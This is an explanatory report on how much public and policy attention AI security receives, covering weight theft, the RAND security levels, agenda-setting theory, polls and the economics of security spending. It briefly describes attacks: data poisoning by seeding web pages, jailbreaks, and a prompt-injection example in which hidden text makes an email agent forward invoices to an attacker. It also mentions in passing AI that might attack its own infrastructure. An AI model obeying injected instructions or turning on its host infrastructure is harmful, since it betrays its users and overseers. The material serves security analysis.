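# Public and Policy Attention to Securing AI Systems

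## What securing an AI system means and how public issues win attention

AI security means protecting artificial intelligence systems, and the secrets and machines behind them, from theft, tampering and manipulation. Much of it is ordinary computer security, since an AI company has servers, passwords and employees like any other firm. Some of it is new, because a finished AI model is a file of numbers that a thief can copy and run, and many AI products take instructions in plain language from anyone who writes to them.

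Many specialists think that companies, governments and the public pay too little attention to securing AI systems. Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) argue in *AI Security Priorities*, an agenda paper meant to steer effort into the field, that the gap between the adoption of AI and readiness to secure it keeps widening. Judging whether the subject gets too little attention requires some knowledge of what attackers can do to an AI system and of how problems come to the attention of officials. Political scientists have studied how officials come to notice problems for more than fifty years.

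### What an attacker can go after

The most valuable thing an AI company holds is usually its model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone with a copy can run and alter the model. The research organisation RAND (2024) cited training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief avoids these costs but still needs the computing power to run the model, which RAND put at under half a cent for roughly 750 words, and the model's architecture (its design before training), which the thief may be able to infer from the weights. The company's monitoring and usage limits do not apply to a stolen copy. In 2023 one of Meta's language models leaked online, and a leak like that cannot be undone.

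RAND listed 38 ways to get at a model's weights. Many would be familiar to any security team, such as unpatched software, guessed passwords, bribed staff, and a $180 USB cable that gives an attacker full remote control of a device. Others are specific to AI, such as distillation, in which someone trains a model on another model's outputs to copy its abilities without stealing the weights.

Data poisoning is another kind of attack, in which someone corrupts training data so that the resulting model misbehaves. Outsiders can do this because developers scrape much of the data from public websites. For example, someone could seed the web with thousands of pages that describe a faulty piece of software as safe. A model trained on those pages may recommend the software but behave normally on every other subject. Data can also leak out of a finished model. *AI Risk Management Should Incorporate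 Both Safety and Security* (Qi, Huang and colleagues, 2024) lists extraction attacks, which recover sensitive training data from the model.

Attackers can also target the running system instead of its training. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to break its own rules, for instance to explain how to build a bomb. Prompt injection is less direct, hiding instructions in text that an AI system reads so that it obeys the attacker. For example, an AI assistant that sorts a manager's email might receive a message telling it, in white letters on a white background, to forward the last ten invoices to the attacker's address. The manager never sees the line, but the assistant reads it. An injected instruction might make a chatbot give a bad answer, but it could make an agent, an AI system that takes actions by itself, send the invoices. Gekker and colleagues' contributors ranked rules for what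 agents may access third in importance among their priorities.

Securing an AI system also means protecting the developer's code and know-how. RAND thought a model's architecture was harder to guard than its weights, because an engineer can remember it and many employees need to know it. An engineer could join a rival and rebuild the design from memory without copying a file. Hackers can also steal source code over a network. In 2022, Microsoft confirmed that a hacking group called Lapsus$ had stolen some of its code.

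### One phrase with three meanings

Organisations use the term "AI security" for different concerns. A bank worried about prompt injection in its customer chatbot wants to protect a deployed system. A frontier developer, meaning a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models, may worry more about spies stealing its model weights. A ministry worried about criminals writing malicious software with a chatbot is concerned with AI as a tool of cyber attack and defence, where the target may contain no AI. The ministry's concern is better described as AI-enabled attack, meaning an attack on some other target carried out by an AI system or with the help of AI.

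Documents in the field differ on what securing an AI system covers. Gekker and colleagues' ten most important priorities include tamper-resistant hardware for weights, permissions for agents, and research into AI that writes less vulnerable code. RAND's 2024 study covered only theft, and left out data poisoning and most prompt injection because neither is a likely step in stealing weights. Anyone who counts how often legislators or newspapers mention AI security therefore needs to know which sense they meant, because the count may otherwise mostly measure fear of hackers using chatbots.

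The senses overlap. Thieves can use a stolen model to attack a third party. Gekker and colleagues call for work on AI systems that might attack the infrastructure they run on, which would make the AI the intruder and its developer the victim.

### Security and safety

The usual distinction between safety and security is whether an adversary is involved. A self-driving car that hits a pedestrian because it misjudged a shadow has a safety problem. If someone had altered a road sign to fool the car's cameras, that would be a security problem. Qi and colleagues add that safety work protects the world from the system, while security work protects the system from attackers.

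They also describe the two as different mathematical problems. Let θ stand for the design of the system and L for the loss when something goes wrong. In safety work the engineer typically minimises the average loss over the situations *x* that ordinary use throws up, a distribution *D*:

min over θ of E[ L(θ, x) ], with x drawn from D

In security work an opponent picks the situation *a*, from the set *A* of everything he is able to do, and picks the worst one:

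min over θ of max over a in A of L(θ, a)

A filter that misses one harmful request in ten thousand does well on the first formula but may do very badly on the second, because an attacker can keep trying until he finds a request that gets through and then use it every time. He also adapts when the developer repairs the filter, so the developer has to keep repairing it indefinitely.

Critics said that jailbreaks hardly mattered because a jailbroken model's bomb recipe was too naive to hurt anyone. Qi and colleagues granted in 2024 that the harm was moderate at the time, but they thought the critics should have focused on the fact that an outsider had broken a guardrail, a property the system was meant to keep. They argued that the same break does more damage as models grow more capable. Their reply seems right, though it asks busy officials to work now against harm that mostly lies ahead, which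 is hard to ask of them.

Researchers disagree about whether security is part of safety or safety is part of security, and the disagreement has practical effects. A US National Science Foundation programme on safe learning systems excluded research on securing them against adversaries, while the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, funded that work under a separate programme. Qi and colleagues worry that academics will ask for "AI safety" rules and mean to include security without saying so, and that officials will understand the term more narrowly and leave security out.

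### The RAND security levels

RAND proposed a scale for how well a developer protects its weights. Each level takes its definition from the attackers it should stop.

| Level | Attackers the system can likely stop | Who that includes |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Hobbyist hackers, and experienced ones who attack at random |
| SL2 | Professionals making a moderate or untargeted effort | Individual professional hackers; capable groups on low-priority jobs |
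| SL3 | Crime syndicates and insiders | Leading criminal hacking groups, industrial spies, disgruntled employees |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading cyber powers | State-sponsored groups and intelligence agencies, in operations that the top nations can mount more than 100 times a year |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable institutions | Rare state operations with a dedicated team and methods tailored to one target |

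To set the requirements for each level, RAND's researchers interviewed 32 experts from AI companies, national security agencies and the security industry. With the experts' help, the researchers scored from 1 to 5 how likely each class of attacker was to succeed with each of the 38 methods against an average technology company. If a class scored above 1 on a method, the defence against that method went into the matching level. Each level adds to the requirements of the one below. SL1 requires measures such as multifactor authentication. SL2 requires weights to be kept on servers and off laptops. At SL3, staff can reach the weights only through software that makes copying hard. At SL4, hardware limits how fast data can leave, which slows the theft of a file that runs to terabytes.

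RAND offered the scale as guidance and said it was not meant to be a complete standard. The experts agreed much more about weak attackers than about states, so the scale's upper levels are less well supported. A company could do well on the scale and still sell an assistant that is vulnerable to prompt injection.

### How problems reach the policy agenda

Many of RAND's national security interviewees said that the vast majority of the top-tier state attacks they knew of had never become public. Such intruders mostly stay inside a network for years before anyone finds them. The attacks may therefore do real harm without producing any images for the news or incidents to count.

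That is a handicap in politics. The policy agenda is the short list of problems that officials are seriously working on at a given time. Cairney and Zahariadis (2016), in *Multiple streams analysis*, stress that problems do not get onto it by any objective measure of importance. Officials have limited time and knowledge, and an almost unlimited number of problems to choose from.

The economist Anthony Downs gave the best-known account of how public interest rises and falls, a five-stage "issue-attention cycle" described in *Up and down with ecology* (1972). At first, a bad condition exists but alarms only some experts or interest groups. Then a dramatic series of events, or something else, alarms the public, who are also very confident that society can fix the problem quickly. Next, people gradually learn what a solution would cost and who would have to give something up. Interest then declines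 as they grow discouraged or bored and a newer issue draws their attention. In the last stage, the problem gets only occasional notice, though more than before the cycle began, because the agencies and programmes created at the peak usually survive. *In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle* (1985) reports that government organisational activity peaked during or just after the period of greatest public concern, which gives the pattern some support.

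Downs thought that problems that go through the cycle tend to share three traits. They hurt a minority, they arise from arrangements that benefit a majority or a powerful few, and they are not exciting, or no longer are. A technical risk with few visible victims fits this description fairly well, but Downs was writing about poverty and smog, which hurt millions of people regardless of media coverage. If nobody can point to a victim, a problem could stay in the first stage indefinitely, alarming experts but getting little attention from anyone else. If something dramatic happened, his account implies that interest would surge, then fade once people saw what a solution would cost, leaving some new offices behind.

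Downs said little about how officials respond to the surge of attention, which John Kingdon examined in his 1984 book *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies*, a study of the US federal government. He described three streams that run more or less independently. In the problem stream, conditions compete for attention, helped by indicators such as the unemployment rate or by sudden events. In the policy stream, specialists develop proposals over years and revise them until they look technically feasible, affordable and acceptable to colleagues. The politics stream consists of elections, changes in the national mood and pressure from organised groups. Major change becomes possible when the streams meet in a short "policy window". Policy entrepreneurs, people who invest time and reputation in a favoured solution, wait for the window and try to join the streams before it closes.

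Solutions often exist before the problems they end up solving, because attention moves on too quickly for anyone to start from nothing. Cairney and Zahariadis suggest that attention to a problem may last only when policymakers know that a solution is available. When a technical risk is hidden, the problem stream is nearly empty, since an undetected theft doesn't change any indicator. The policy stream may still be full, because specialists can write standards and draft bills without public interest. Cheap, finished proposals would then probably get through a brief window, while expensive ones would be scaled back or miss it.

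Reaching the agenda also does not guarantee that a proposal will be adopted. *From Agenda Setting to Policy Adoption* (Signé, 2026) reviews later versions of the framework that add a separate "decision window", in which party numbers and veto powers determine whether a proposal becomes policy. It also reports a 2024 study by Schiff of social media and the US Congress, which found that public attention to AI led policymakers' attention only when people discussed AI's economic side, and not when they discussed its ethics. A surge of public interest in AI therefore does not necessarily draw policymakers' attention to every AI problem.

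The framework's weakness is that it is loose enough for almost any outcome to look like streams that met or failed to meet. In *Multiple Streams and Policy Ambiguity*, DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis repeat the complaint that scholars use Kingdon's vocabulary without sharing his definitions.

Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones set out to explain why most policies barely change for decades and then some change enormously. *Positive and Negative Feedback in Politics* attributes the long periods of stability to "policy monopolies", in which a small set of institutions controls who may take part in decisions about an issue, and a settled image of the issue controls how people discuss it. Outside pressure meets counter-pressure, much as a drop in temperature triggers a thermostat, and insiders can dismiss critics as uninformed. Baumgartner and Jones call this negative feedback.

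The bursts come from positive feedback, where one change makes the next more likely. Politicians and officials copy each other. They also attend to only a few sides of a complicated question at once, so their position can flip when a neglected side becomes prominent, even if their view of the facts has not changed. When Congress debated permanent trade relations with China in 2000, advocates argued over whether the vote was really about labour standards, human rights, nuclear proliferation or something else. Moving an issue to a different venue can have a similar effect. The US tobacco settlement owed much to legal theories from Mississippi's attorney general, who was outside the usual federal arena.

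A policy monopoly can easily form around a technical subject, since few outsiders can follow the discussion. Applied to AI theft, the theory suggests that companies and a few specialists would handle it as a commercial matter for a long time. Officials elsewhere would then begin to see it as, say, a matter of national defence, and policy would change more in a year than in the previous ten. The size of the change would be a poor measure of how much the danger had grown. After such a burst, Downs would expect the public to get bored, while Baumgartner and Jones would expect new institutions, which may then hold the new policy in place for another long period.

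In both accounts, the process can start with a focusing event, a sudden, visible event that moves a problem up the policy agenda. Thomas Birkland (1998), in *Focusing Events, Mobilization, and Agenda Setting*, examined natural disasters and industrial accidents and found that most such events changed the dominant issues in their field. They could also prompt interest groups to act, some to widen the debate and others to contain it. The effect varied with the event and the community around it. An accident has more effect in a field with organised groups ready to use it.

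His later work is more cautious. In *Focusing Events, Ambiguity, and Time*, Birkland (2019) writes that an event doesn't guarantee policy change and must be accompanied by something else, such as an existing trend or a deadlock ready to break. Large events also become symbols, which each side interprets to suit its own proposals. He admits that nobody can tell how "focal" an event was until its effects have appeared. He looked for those effects over two years.

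Birkland defines a potential focusing event as one that is rare and harmful, affects a particular community, and becomes known to the public and elites at the same time. An oil spill qualifies, and pictures of oiled wildlife accounted for much of the *Exxon Valdez* accident's political effect. A secret theft of model weights does not meet the last condition, because the company or an intelligence agency knows first, may be alone in knowing for years, and has some say in what is disclosed and when. Even a publicised theft would cause no deaths or property damage, which Birkland used to measure an event's size. One side could call it espionage and another could call it corporate carelessness, and each interpretation implies a different remedy. Birkland's work suggests that thefts that stay secret would have no political effect, while publicised ones would lead to a dispute over what happened,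 in which groups that were already organised have the advantage.

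## How much attention AI security receives

Theories of agenda-setting suggest that a danger as hidden as model theft will get little attention, but the evidence only partly supports this. It comes from counts of how often government documents and news stories mention AI risks, and from surveys of voters and organisations by pollsters and business groups. US federal documents mention AI security more often than any other AI risk, though usually in only a few sentences. News outlets gave it much less space than AI misuse, at least up to late 2024, and pollsters seldom ask about it.

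### US federal documents

*Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) provides the most detailed count. It covers 684 US federal documents on AI from AGORA, an archive maintained by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). The documents include bills, laws, executive orders and agency guidance whose last major activity fell between January 2020 and 20 January 2026. A language model scored each document from 1 to 3 on each of 24 AI risks.

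A score of 1 means the document doesn't mention the risk. A score of 2 means a brief mention, at most a few sentences, with no specific measures. A score of 3, which the researchers call "good coverage", requires measures with clear procedures, typically in a paragraph or more. For example, a bill that directs an agency to consider the risk of outsiders tampering with its AI would score 2. A bill that requires the agency to test its AI systems every year, and specifies how to test them and where to report flaws, would probably score 3.

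Hung and colleagues use the scores to calculate breadth and depth. Breadth is the share of all documents that mention a risk, and depth is the share of those documents that reach good coverage. Their category for AI security is "AI system security vulnerabilities and attacks". It covers weaknesses in AI systems, in the software tools that developers build them with and in hardware, where the weakness leads to a break-in, a leak or manipulation of the system. The category was absent from 352 documents, 259 mentioned it briefly and 73 gave it good coverage:

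breadth = (259 + 73) / 684 = 332 / 684 = 48.5%

depth = 73 / 332 = 22.0%

The table compares AI security with some of the other risks.

| Risk | Documents that mention it | Breadth | Documents with good coverage | Depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI system security vulnerabilities and attacks | 332 | 48.5% | 73 | 22.0% |
| Governance failure | 267 | 39.0% | 107 | 40.1% |
| Lack of capability or robustness | 261 | 38.2% | 71 | 27.2% |
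| Competitive dynamics | 251 | 36.7% | 41 | 16.3% |
| Compromise of privacy | 184 | 26.9% | 48 | 26.1% |
| Lack of transparency | 163 | 23.8% | 72 | 44.2% |
| Cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm | 112 | 16.4% | 48 | 42.9% |
| Exposure to toxic content | 38 | 5.6% | 17 | 44.7% |

AI security ranks first of the 24 risks for breadth, but 17th for depth among the 23 risks that at least one document mentions. Shallow treatment is normal in these documents, since no risk reached a depth of 50%.

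AI security's depth is low partly because its breadth is high. Hundreds of passing mentions lower a risk's depth even when many other documents cover it in detail. Toxic content has the highest depth of any risk, but only 17 documents cover it in detail. AI security has 73 such documents, more than any other risk except governance failure. AI security therefore does not seem neglected in federal documents compared with other AI risks.

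Some of the brief mentions look empty. Hung and colleagues describe documents that require a roadmap for monitoring security vulnerabilities but give no criteria for assessing them. Others call for departments to coordinate on cybersecurity without making any of them responsible. An official could satisfy either instruction without making any system harder to attack. The researchers suggest that vague wording may be symbolic, but also that legislators may want to leave room for change or avoid overlap with existing safety standards.

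Hung and colleagues count mentions of cyberattacks and weapons that involve AI separately from mentions of AI security, which helps show whether official discussion of AI security is really about hackers using chatbots. Only 112 documents mention AI-enabled attacks, about a third as many as mention AI security. But documents that mention these attacks are nearly twice as likely to set out measures against them as documents that mention AI security are to set out measures to improve it. This comparison is less certain because the paper's appendix swaps the definitions of the cyberattack and fraud categories, so the counts may be swapped too. If they are, 160 documents mention AI-enabled attacks, still less than half as many as mention AI security, and 62 cover them well.

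### How far to trust the count

Anthropic's language model Claude Sonnet 4.5 did the scoring. According to CSET, the team chose it after comparing five models with six human reviewers on only six documents. The MIT AI Risk Initiative, which runs the scoring project with CSET, warns that the models tend to count a document as covering a risk when it merely contains governance language.

An error of that kind would make AI security look broader and shallower than it is. If 60 of the 259 brief mentions were false, removing them would lower breadth from 48.5% to 39.8% and raise depth from 22.0% to 26.8%. AI security would still rank first if the counts for the other risks stayed the same, with 272 documents to governance failure's 267. The order at the top has already changed once. In CSET's account of the pilot, which covered more than 950 documents from the same archive, governance failure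 ranked first and AI security second. The MIT AI Risk Repository's *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape* (2026) announced an update in April that covered more than 1,000 documents. After that update, the initiative ranked AI security first.

The figures also weight all documents equally, so a bill that never reached a vote counts as much as a law. Some of the "documents" are single sections of longer acts. One such section, on hydrology research fellowships at the National Weather Service, names AI as a possible research topic and counts as much as a major executive order. There is no reason to expect that section to discuss stolen model weights, so a breadth of 100% is not a sensible target, and it is hard to say what would be.

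AGORA mostly leaves out general laws that affect AI without mentioning it. This gap matters more for AI security than for many other risks, because much of AI security is ordinary computer security and general rules may already cover part of it. AGORA also lacks classified documents. The count stops on 20 January 2026, so it excludes bills and orders from later that year.

Hung and colleagues did try to compare attention with need, though they did so for sectors of the economy and not for each risk as a whole. In a separate survey in late 2025, 272 experts rated how vulnerable each sector was to each risk, from 1 to 5. Let *v* be that rating, *s* the share of the documents on a risk that also mention the sector, and *d* the share of those documents with good coverage. The researchers calculate the gap between vulnerability and coverage as

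gap = (v − 1)/4 − √(s × d′), where d′ = 0.1 + 0.9d

The first term puts the experts' rating on a scale from 0 to 1. The square root is a geometric mean, which stays low if a sector gets many mentions but little detail. The 0.1 stops coverage from falling to zero when every mention is brief. For example, if experts rate a sector 5 and it appears in 30% of the documents on a risk, with a depth of 22%, its gap is 1 − √(0.3 × 0.298), or about 0.70.

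Hung and colleagues combined the gaps across all the risks and found the largest totals in finance and health care. Adding depth to the calculation also widened the gap for national security and the information sector, two sectors they associate with frontier AI. The researchers acknowledge that the score is useful for ranking sectors but can't establish neglect. They note that experts rated most sectors above 2.5 and that policy documents are usually too narrow to mention every sector, so the gap is positive for most combinations of risk and sector whatever legislators do.

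A framework can also address a risk in detail without any enforcement. *Most AI governance doesn't govern*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, scored a range of AI governance frameworks against a list of risks. Only 2% of the framework-risk pairs had provisions backed by enforcement, and almost all of those were in two European laws, the AI Act and the Digital Services Act. Measured by enforcement, nearly every AI risk gets little attention, and AI security is unlikely to be a large exception.

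### News coverage

*Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) collected 31,252 English-language articles on AI from the United States, the United Kingdom, India, Australia, Israel and South Africa, published between January 2022 and October 2024. The researchers used OpenAI's GPT-4o to pick out articles that described an effect of AI, summarise any harms and sort them into seven categories. The model found 36,793 harms in 12,385 articles.

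The "privacy and security" category appeared in 1,850 of the 12,385 harm-reporting articles across the six countries, or 14.9%, ranging from 14.4% in the United States to 18.8% in Israel. Only human-computer interaction, which is mainly about people relying on AI too much, got less coverage. Socioeconomic and environmental harms appeared in 36.1% of the articles, and malicious use of AI in 33.1%.

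AI security's share must be lower than 14.9%, because the category also includes privacy. It would cover a story about a chatbot that revealed someone's medical history as well as one about thieves copying a model. Allaham and colleagues did not publish separate figures for the two. Even if all of those articles had been about attacks on AI, the misuse of AI would still have appeared more than twice as often, but misuse is a wide category that includes disinformation, surveillance and fraud as well as cyberattacks.

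The method may have widened the difference. The search used 40 terms, most of them general ones such as "language model" and "ChatGPT". It also included "deepfake", "autonomous weapon" and "synthetic media", which would tend to bring in stories about misuse, but no term that would do the same for stories about attacks on AI. The researchers could retrieve only 17.5% of the articles they had identified, because others had disappeared or were behind paywalls and sign-up pages. Specialist reporting on cybersecurity for paying subscribers would therefore be missing. The sorting seems fairly reliable. GPT-4o's labels for 300 harms scored 0.90 out of 1 on a standard measure of agreement with the researchers' hand labels.

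Privacy and security received modest coverage in all six countries, and was also the only category in which the differences between countries were small enough to be due to chance. Within the United States, the amount of coverage varied with an outlet's political leaning, but the researchers found no politicised language in it. Such language was very common in articles on misuse and discrimination, where right-leaning outlets worried about "woke" AI and left-leaning ones about far-right propaganda.

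*Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (2025), a larger study by the same researchers, covers 42,853 articles from 27 countries over the same period. This time the researchers developed the categories from the articles instead of using an existing list: societal, legal and rights-related, content safety, cognitive, existential and environmental risks. Attacks on AI may fall under one of these headings, but they were not prominent enough to get their own.

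Both studies stop in October 2024, so they don't cover the press response to events in 2025 and 2026. In April 2026, for example, Anthropic gave only a vetted group of defenders access to Claude Mythos, a model that can find and exploit flaws in widely used software. Such news would probably increase coverage of attacks that use AI first, but its effect on coverage of attacks on AI systems is harder to predict.

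### Opinion polls

Pollsters often ask Americans about AI and national security, but usually about AI as a weapon. In 2025 Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), a US think tank, asked adults how likely foreign governments were to use AI to attack the United States in the next two decades. Vigers and Lall report in *American Views on AI, National Security in 5 Charts* that 87% thought it at least somewhat likely, including 43% who thought it very likely. The news site Semafor covered the result that October under the headline *Americans widely expect AI-fueled attacks, poll finds*.

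A poll for Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, asked a similar question and got a similar answer. MacKenzie's *Voters Concerned About AI National Security Risks* reports that 76% of more than 2,000 registered voters thought foreign actors were likely to use AI to harm the country. Morning Consult ran the poll on 13–15 February, during Donald Trump's second term. The headline result was about attacks that use AI, although the group was also interested in attacks on AI systems and had held a panel on distillation and the theft of model weights the week before it published the poll.

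In other questions, respondents could take the word "security" either way. In *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security*, another report on the 2025 Gallup survey, Vigers and Lall write that 80% of adults wanted the government to keep rules for "AI safety and data security" even if AI developed more slowly as a result. Only 9% preferred faster development. Gallup did not ask which rules people had in mind. Many respondents may have been thinking of their own bank details or medical records, and probably few were thinking of an AI company's servers.

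The wording in Americans for Responsible Innovation's *National Tracking Poll* (2026) comes closer. Morning Consult surveyed 750 Republican voters on 8–10 May 2026, and 83% were very or somewhat concerned that advanced AI systems "could be exploited" by foreign adversaries, terrorists or criminals to cause serious harm to Americans. However, "exploited" could mean hijacking an AI system or just opening an account and asking for help with a cyberattack. In the same poll, 85% supported independent audits to check that AI companies' systems "are secure and do not pose major national security risks". This question covers the protection of AI systems but combines it with avoiding national security risks, so it is unclear which of the two persuaded respondents.

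*Voters Overwhelmingly Support White House Draft Executive Order to Protect Americans* (Mitchell, 2026) reports another poll from that month, on vetting new models. The Institute for Family Studies and YouGov surveyed 1,000 Americans, and 82% wanted the White House to vet AI systems for safety. The headline described the plan as protection from cyber threats, so here too the AI system was presented as the source of danger.

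The AI Policy Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for a more cautious approach to AI, surveyed 1,007 likely voters online on 10–11 June 2026 for *The AI Safety Majority* (2026). In the survey, 71% of Republicans and 65% of Democrats supported cybersecurity requirements for AI developers. The difference between the parties may not be real, because the margin of error was 4.2 points for the whole sample and wider for each party. Cybersecurity was one of 15 measures on which the institute compared the parties, and the others were mostly about testing, human control and exports.

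In a forced-choice question, 78% of the survey's respondents preferred mandatory "safety and security" standards and 8% preferred no regulation. As described in the question, the standards would have to prevent people from using AI to make biological weapons and prevent AI from escaping human control. A politician could cite the 78% as support for AI security, although the question included nothing about protecting models from theft.

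Eight days later the institute polled another 1,023 likely voters. AI Policy Institute's *Bipartisan Majorities Back Three AI Chip Security Bills, New AIPI Poll Finds* (2026) reports that two-thirds put keeping powerful AI away from America's adversaries ahead of faster innovation, while 21% put innovation first. A government can keep AI from an adversary by stopping theft or by refusing to sell chips, and these bills were about chips.

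An earlier poll by the institute had a clearer result. TIME reported that a majority of voters favoured stricter security at AI companies and worried that China would steal their most powerful models. Voters therefore seem to take the theft of models seriously when someone describes it to them. But the institute has a cause to promote, and respondents can endorse stricter security without having thought about it before or having to pay for it. The poll is therefore better evidence that voters would accept stricter security than that they already think about it.

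Several of the most recent surveys, including one of specialists, focus on topics other than AI security. Gallup's *SCSP American Priorities for AI* (2026), the follow-up to the 2025 survey, questioned 3,152 adults in June 2026, and its headline findings cover how people use AI, whether they trust it and how it will affect jobs. Pew Research Center (2026) surveyed adults on 22–28 June and reported their views on whether the United States should lead the world in AI and whether AI will widen the gap between rich and poor countries. *AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, 2026) presents a survey designed to record national security professionals' views on how soon advanced AI will arrive and how likely people are to lose control of it.

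The issues voters name as priorities are a better guide to attention. In *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, Jain (2026) describes a poll of 3,008 registered voters that the magazine The Argument ran between 29 May and 3 June 2026. Although 27% thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, only 6% put AI among their two most important issues. The share who prioritize AI security is presumably smaller still. Public concern about attacks on AI may be real but too weak to change many people's votes.

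### Organisations that use AI

Attention has grown most visibly among organisations that buy and use AI. In its annual cybersecurity survey, the World Economic Forum asked respondents whether their organisation had "a process in place to assess the security of AI tools before deploying them". In the 2025 edition, 37% said yes. The Forum's *Global Cybersecurity Outlook 2026* (2026) reports that the figure rose to 64% a year later. The 2026 survey covered 804 executives, academics, officials and civil society figures in 92 countries, according to AB magazine's *Companies strengthen cyber defences*.

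The rise is large, but a company could answer yes if it only sends each supplier a short questionnaire and files the reply. The 64% consists of 40% who review their tools periodically and 24% who check them once. A single check is a weak defence because suppliers update the models and attackers keep finding new prompts that get past the safeguards. Some of the rise may come from differences in who answered each year.

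More organisations use AI for cybersecurity than have a process for checking their AI tools. In the 2026 survey, 77% had adopted AI for cybersecurity tasks such as spotting fraudulent emails. According to World Economic Forum figures, 36% had no process for checking AI tools. If the same people answered both questions, at least 13% of organisations used AI for security without such a process, because the two groups add up to 113%.

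In the survey's 2025 edition, 47% also named attackers' growing abilities as their main concern about generative AI, and 22% named data leaks. In 2026, leaks came first with 34%, and attackers' abilities fell to 29%. Some leaks involve no attacker, as when an employee pastes a customer list into a public chatbot, so the change may not mean that concern has moved from attacks using AI to the security of AI itself.

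The Forum's question is about organisations that deploy AI tools, so it doesn't measure how well frontier developers protect their model weights. A bank may check every chatbot it buys without knowing whether the company that trained the model could keep out a foreign intelligence service.

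## Why companies may spend too little on security

Outside pressure on AI developers to improve security matters only if they would otherwise spend less on it than the rest of society needs them to. Developers already have an incentive to guard their model weights, which are expensive to produce and which rivals would like to have. If that incentive were enough, developers would protect the weights well even if voters and journalists seldom thought about AI security, much as jewellers buy safes without a public campaign.

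Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher who used to work at OpenAI, argues in *Why Security Comes First* that AI companies would spend too little on security. He wrote the essay shortly before Donald Trump returned to office in January 2025. A company bears most of the cost of its own security, he argues, but a theft may harm a whole country or the world. If a foreign intelligence service stole a model and used it to break into hospitals, the hospitals would have to deal with the damage, and the developer probably wouldn't pay for it. Economists call this an externality, a cost of someone's decision that falls on others.

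The company may escape even its own share of the loss. With lax security, it may never detect a theft, and if it does, the public may never hear of it. Customers, investors and regulators can't punish a company for a theft they don't know about. A careless company may even look safer than a careful one, because a company that monitors its networks closely will discover more break-ins.

Companies may also hold back because tightening security alone might slow their research and products, which would help their competitors. Brundage therefore wants developers to tighten security together, so that none falls behind by going first. He expects companies to avoid getting far ahead of each other on security until governments, civil society or the public put strong pressure on them.

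Brundage admits that companies also have reasons to cut corners on safety (preventing accidents). He thinks they have weaker incentives for security, at least at the standard he has in mind, though he doesn't argue the comparison in detail. One point in his favour is that people usually know which company developed a chatbot that causes an accident, while the victims of an attack that uses a stolen model may never learn which model it was.

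### The economics of computer security

Much of this argument is older than the AI industry. Ross Anderson, a computer scientist at Cambridge, wrote in *Why Information Security is Hard* (2001) that bad incentives explained insecure computers at least as well as bad technology did. One of his examples was fraud at cash machines. In the United States, when a customer disputed a withdrawal, the bank had to prove that the customer was mistaken or lying. In Britain, Norway and the Netherlands, the customer had to prove the bank wrong, which was almost impossible. Banks in those countries grew careless, which eventually led to widespread fraud. American banks spent less on security but had much less fraud, because they spent the money more effectively.

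The example suggests that a large security budget is weak evidence of good security. A company that won't bear the loss has less reason to find out what works than one that will, and may buy whatever looks good to an auditor.

Anderson also repeated the economist Hal Varian's observation that computer owners might happily spend $100 on software to protect their own machines but probably wouldn't spend even $1 to stop attackers from using those machines against Amazon. An AI developer is in a similar position if the likely thief wants to use its model to attack someone else.

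Anderson thought it rational for firms to "ship it on Tuesday and get it right by version 3" in markets where one firm tends to win most of the customers. He was writing about products like Windows, which users find hard to leave. Customers can probably switch between AI models more easily, but developers still think speed decides who wins. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a commentary on the company's October 2026 prospectus, Zvi Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals unless it gets AI to improve AI.

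Customers can't easily reward good security either, because they can't see it. Anderson compared security products to used cars. Suppose half the cars for sale are worth $3,000 and half $1,000, and only the sellers know which is which. Buyers won't pay $3,000 for a car that may be a bad one, so the owners of good cars stop selling them. An AI company that spent heavily on security would have trouble proving it, since a detailed description of its defences would also help attackers. It might therefore be unable to charge more than a careless competitor.

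The White House Council of Economic Advisers made this argument in *The Cost of Malicious Cyber Activity to the U.S. Economy* (2018), which warned that externalities may lead to "rational underinvestment" in cybersecurity by private firms. The underinvestment is rational in that managers can correctly weigh their own company's costs and benefits and still leave other people badly exposed.

### A model of security spending

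Gordon and Loeb (2002), in *The Economics of Information Security Investment*, worked out how much a firm should spend to protect a given set of information. Let *v* be the chance that an attack succeeds if the firm spends nothing extra, *L* the loss, *z* the extra spending and *S(z)* the chance of a breach that remains. Gordon and Loeb multiply the loss by the chance that anyone attacks at all, but a frontier developer can assume that someone will. The firm picks *z* to maximise

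(v − S(z))L − z

The first part of the formula is the expected loss that the spending prevents, and the second is its cost. In one simple version of the model,

S(z) = v/(1 + az)

where *a* measures how much protection each dollar buys. If *a* is 1 per $100 million, the first $100 million halves the risk, but halving it again takes another $200 million. An extra dollar is worth spending as long as it lowers the expected loss by more than a dollar. The reduction from an extra dollar is avL/(1 + az)², and setting this equal to 1 gives the best amount:

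z* = (√(avL) − 1)/a

Suppose a developer has a 40% chance of losing its weights if it spends nothing extra, *a* is 1 per $100 million, and a theft would cost the company $5 billion. Then *avL* is 20, and the company should spend about $347 million, which reduces the risk to 8.9%. These numbers are illustrative, as are the others in the table.

| Whose losses count | Loss per theft | Best spending | Remaining risk |
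|---|---|---|---|
| The company's own, if half of all thefts cost it nothing because they go unnoticed | $2.5 billion on average | $216 million | 12.6% |
| The company's own | $5 billion | $347 million | 8.9% |
| Everyone's | $50 billion | $1.31 billion | 2.8% |

Raising security spending from $347 million to $1.31 billion costs another $967 million and lowers society's expected loss by about $3.1 billion, which is well worth it for society. But the company bears only a tenth of the loss. Its shareholders would reasonably object to spending $967 million to save the company about $306 million.

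Unnoticed thefts could reduce security spending more than the table suggests. With these numbers, a company that expects to lose $250 million or less from a theft has no financial reason to spend extra on security. Its expected loss would fall to that level if 95% of thefts cost it nothing. RAND's interviewees said that most top-tier state attacks stay secret, so a very high share is conceivable for the most skilled attackers. However, a theft can cost a company money without becoming public.

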